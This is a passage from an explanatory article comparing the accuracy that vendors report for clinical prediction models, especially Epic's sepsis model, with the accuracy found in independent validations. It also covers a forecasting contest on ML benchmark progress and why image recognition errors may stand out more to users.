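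The closest counterpart to the imaging studies of sellers' claims is research on models from Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records in many US hospitals. The models use those records to predict events such as sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 independent studies with more than 2.3 million patients in total. The table compares its results with Epic's own figures.

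| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in independent studies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.11–0.18 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

(The last row rests on one independent study.)

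Three of the six Epic models lost more than 0.10. In the review of 86 radiology algorithms, about a quarter lost at least 0.10 on external data, and half lost less than 0.05 or nothing. Epic's models therefore did no better than the radiology algorithms and may have done worse, but six models from one company are too few to represent all medical prediction. The radiology review also included research software that was not for sale.

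The sepsis model became well known after Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they tested, the model identified a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

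Part of that gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined when sepsis began using billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. The expected and measured figures therefore describe slightly different tasks, as when two clinics grade the same eye photograph by different rules.

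The result also depends heavily on the hospital. In another study that Patel and colleagues include, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (matching the top of Epic's range). According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

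Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. The table gives results at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site. The model gave no usable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. The last column counts those patients as missed.

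| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Precision | Sepsis cases left out | Sensitivity if they count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The reliability gap in AUC had nearly disappeared, and at two sites it was negative. Each site had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, which probably helped. The mix of patients may also have helped, since half of the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, and a model can easily rank a brief visit for a minor complaint below a serious infection.

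That would also fit the results for the first version, which Wong, Currey and colleagues tested on the same visits. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, mostly better than in the earlier studies but worse than the new version's at every site. Still, 74% to 87% of the new version's alarms were false, depending on the health system, which would be expected even from a fairly good model because so few patients have sepsis.

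### Forecasts of progress

People also have expectations about how fast models will improve. In August 2021, a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve difficult maths problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
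| MMLU | Answer school and professional exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, altered to fool the model | Classify tiny pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

Robustness to altered pictures was the only measure that fell short of the forecast, while both language benchmarks improved much faster than expected. The shortfall was within the forecasters' 90% range, as was the result for video, which is also a visual task. Only the two language results fell outside that range. The comparison therefore seems to give only weak support to the view that image recognition disappoints people more than other applications do.

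The best MATH result came out on the day the forecasts were due to be scored, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasts look much better. MATH also started from a score of only 6.9%, which left far more room for a surprise.

Four benchmarks over one year can't establish a general difference between vision and language. The CIFAR-10 test used pictures deliberately altered to cause mistakes, which is a different problem from a new camera or an unfamiliar kitchen. The direction of the error can also change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected more progress in 2025 than occurred.

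### What may set images apart

Performance typically drops less on tabular data than on images, possibly because images vary in ways that most records do not. A new camera or a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, whereas a patient's age is the same number in any hospital's database. But records also depend on how people produce them. Hospitals define sepsis differently, and doctors order tests at different points in an illness, so two databases with identical columns can still describe different things.

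Shortcuts also occur outside image recognition. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the first sepsis model did poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by following the doctor's suspicion and still give little useful warning. A skin cancer model can similarly score well by relying on the surgical ink around a suspicious mole.

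Users' expectations may differ more between applications than the models' performance does. Most people recognise a chair or a gun without effort, and may assume that software able to name a thousand objects can recognise them just as easily. They can't judge so easily who will repay a loan or develop sepsis. Practised readers read almost as effortlessly as they see, so users may expect just as much from language models. This explanation is still a guess, because none of the studies compared here asked users what accuracy they expected.

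Image recognition mistakes are also easier to notice. Anyone shown the image from Kenwood High School can judge whether it looks like a gun. When a sepsis model gives a patient too low a score, the number doesn't look wrong, and the hospital learns of the miss only if someone later compares the scores with the patients' records.
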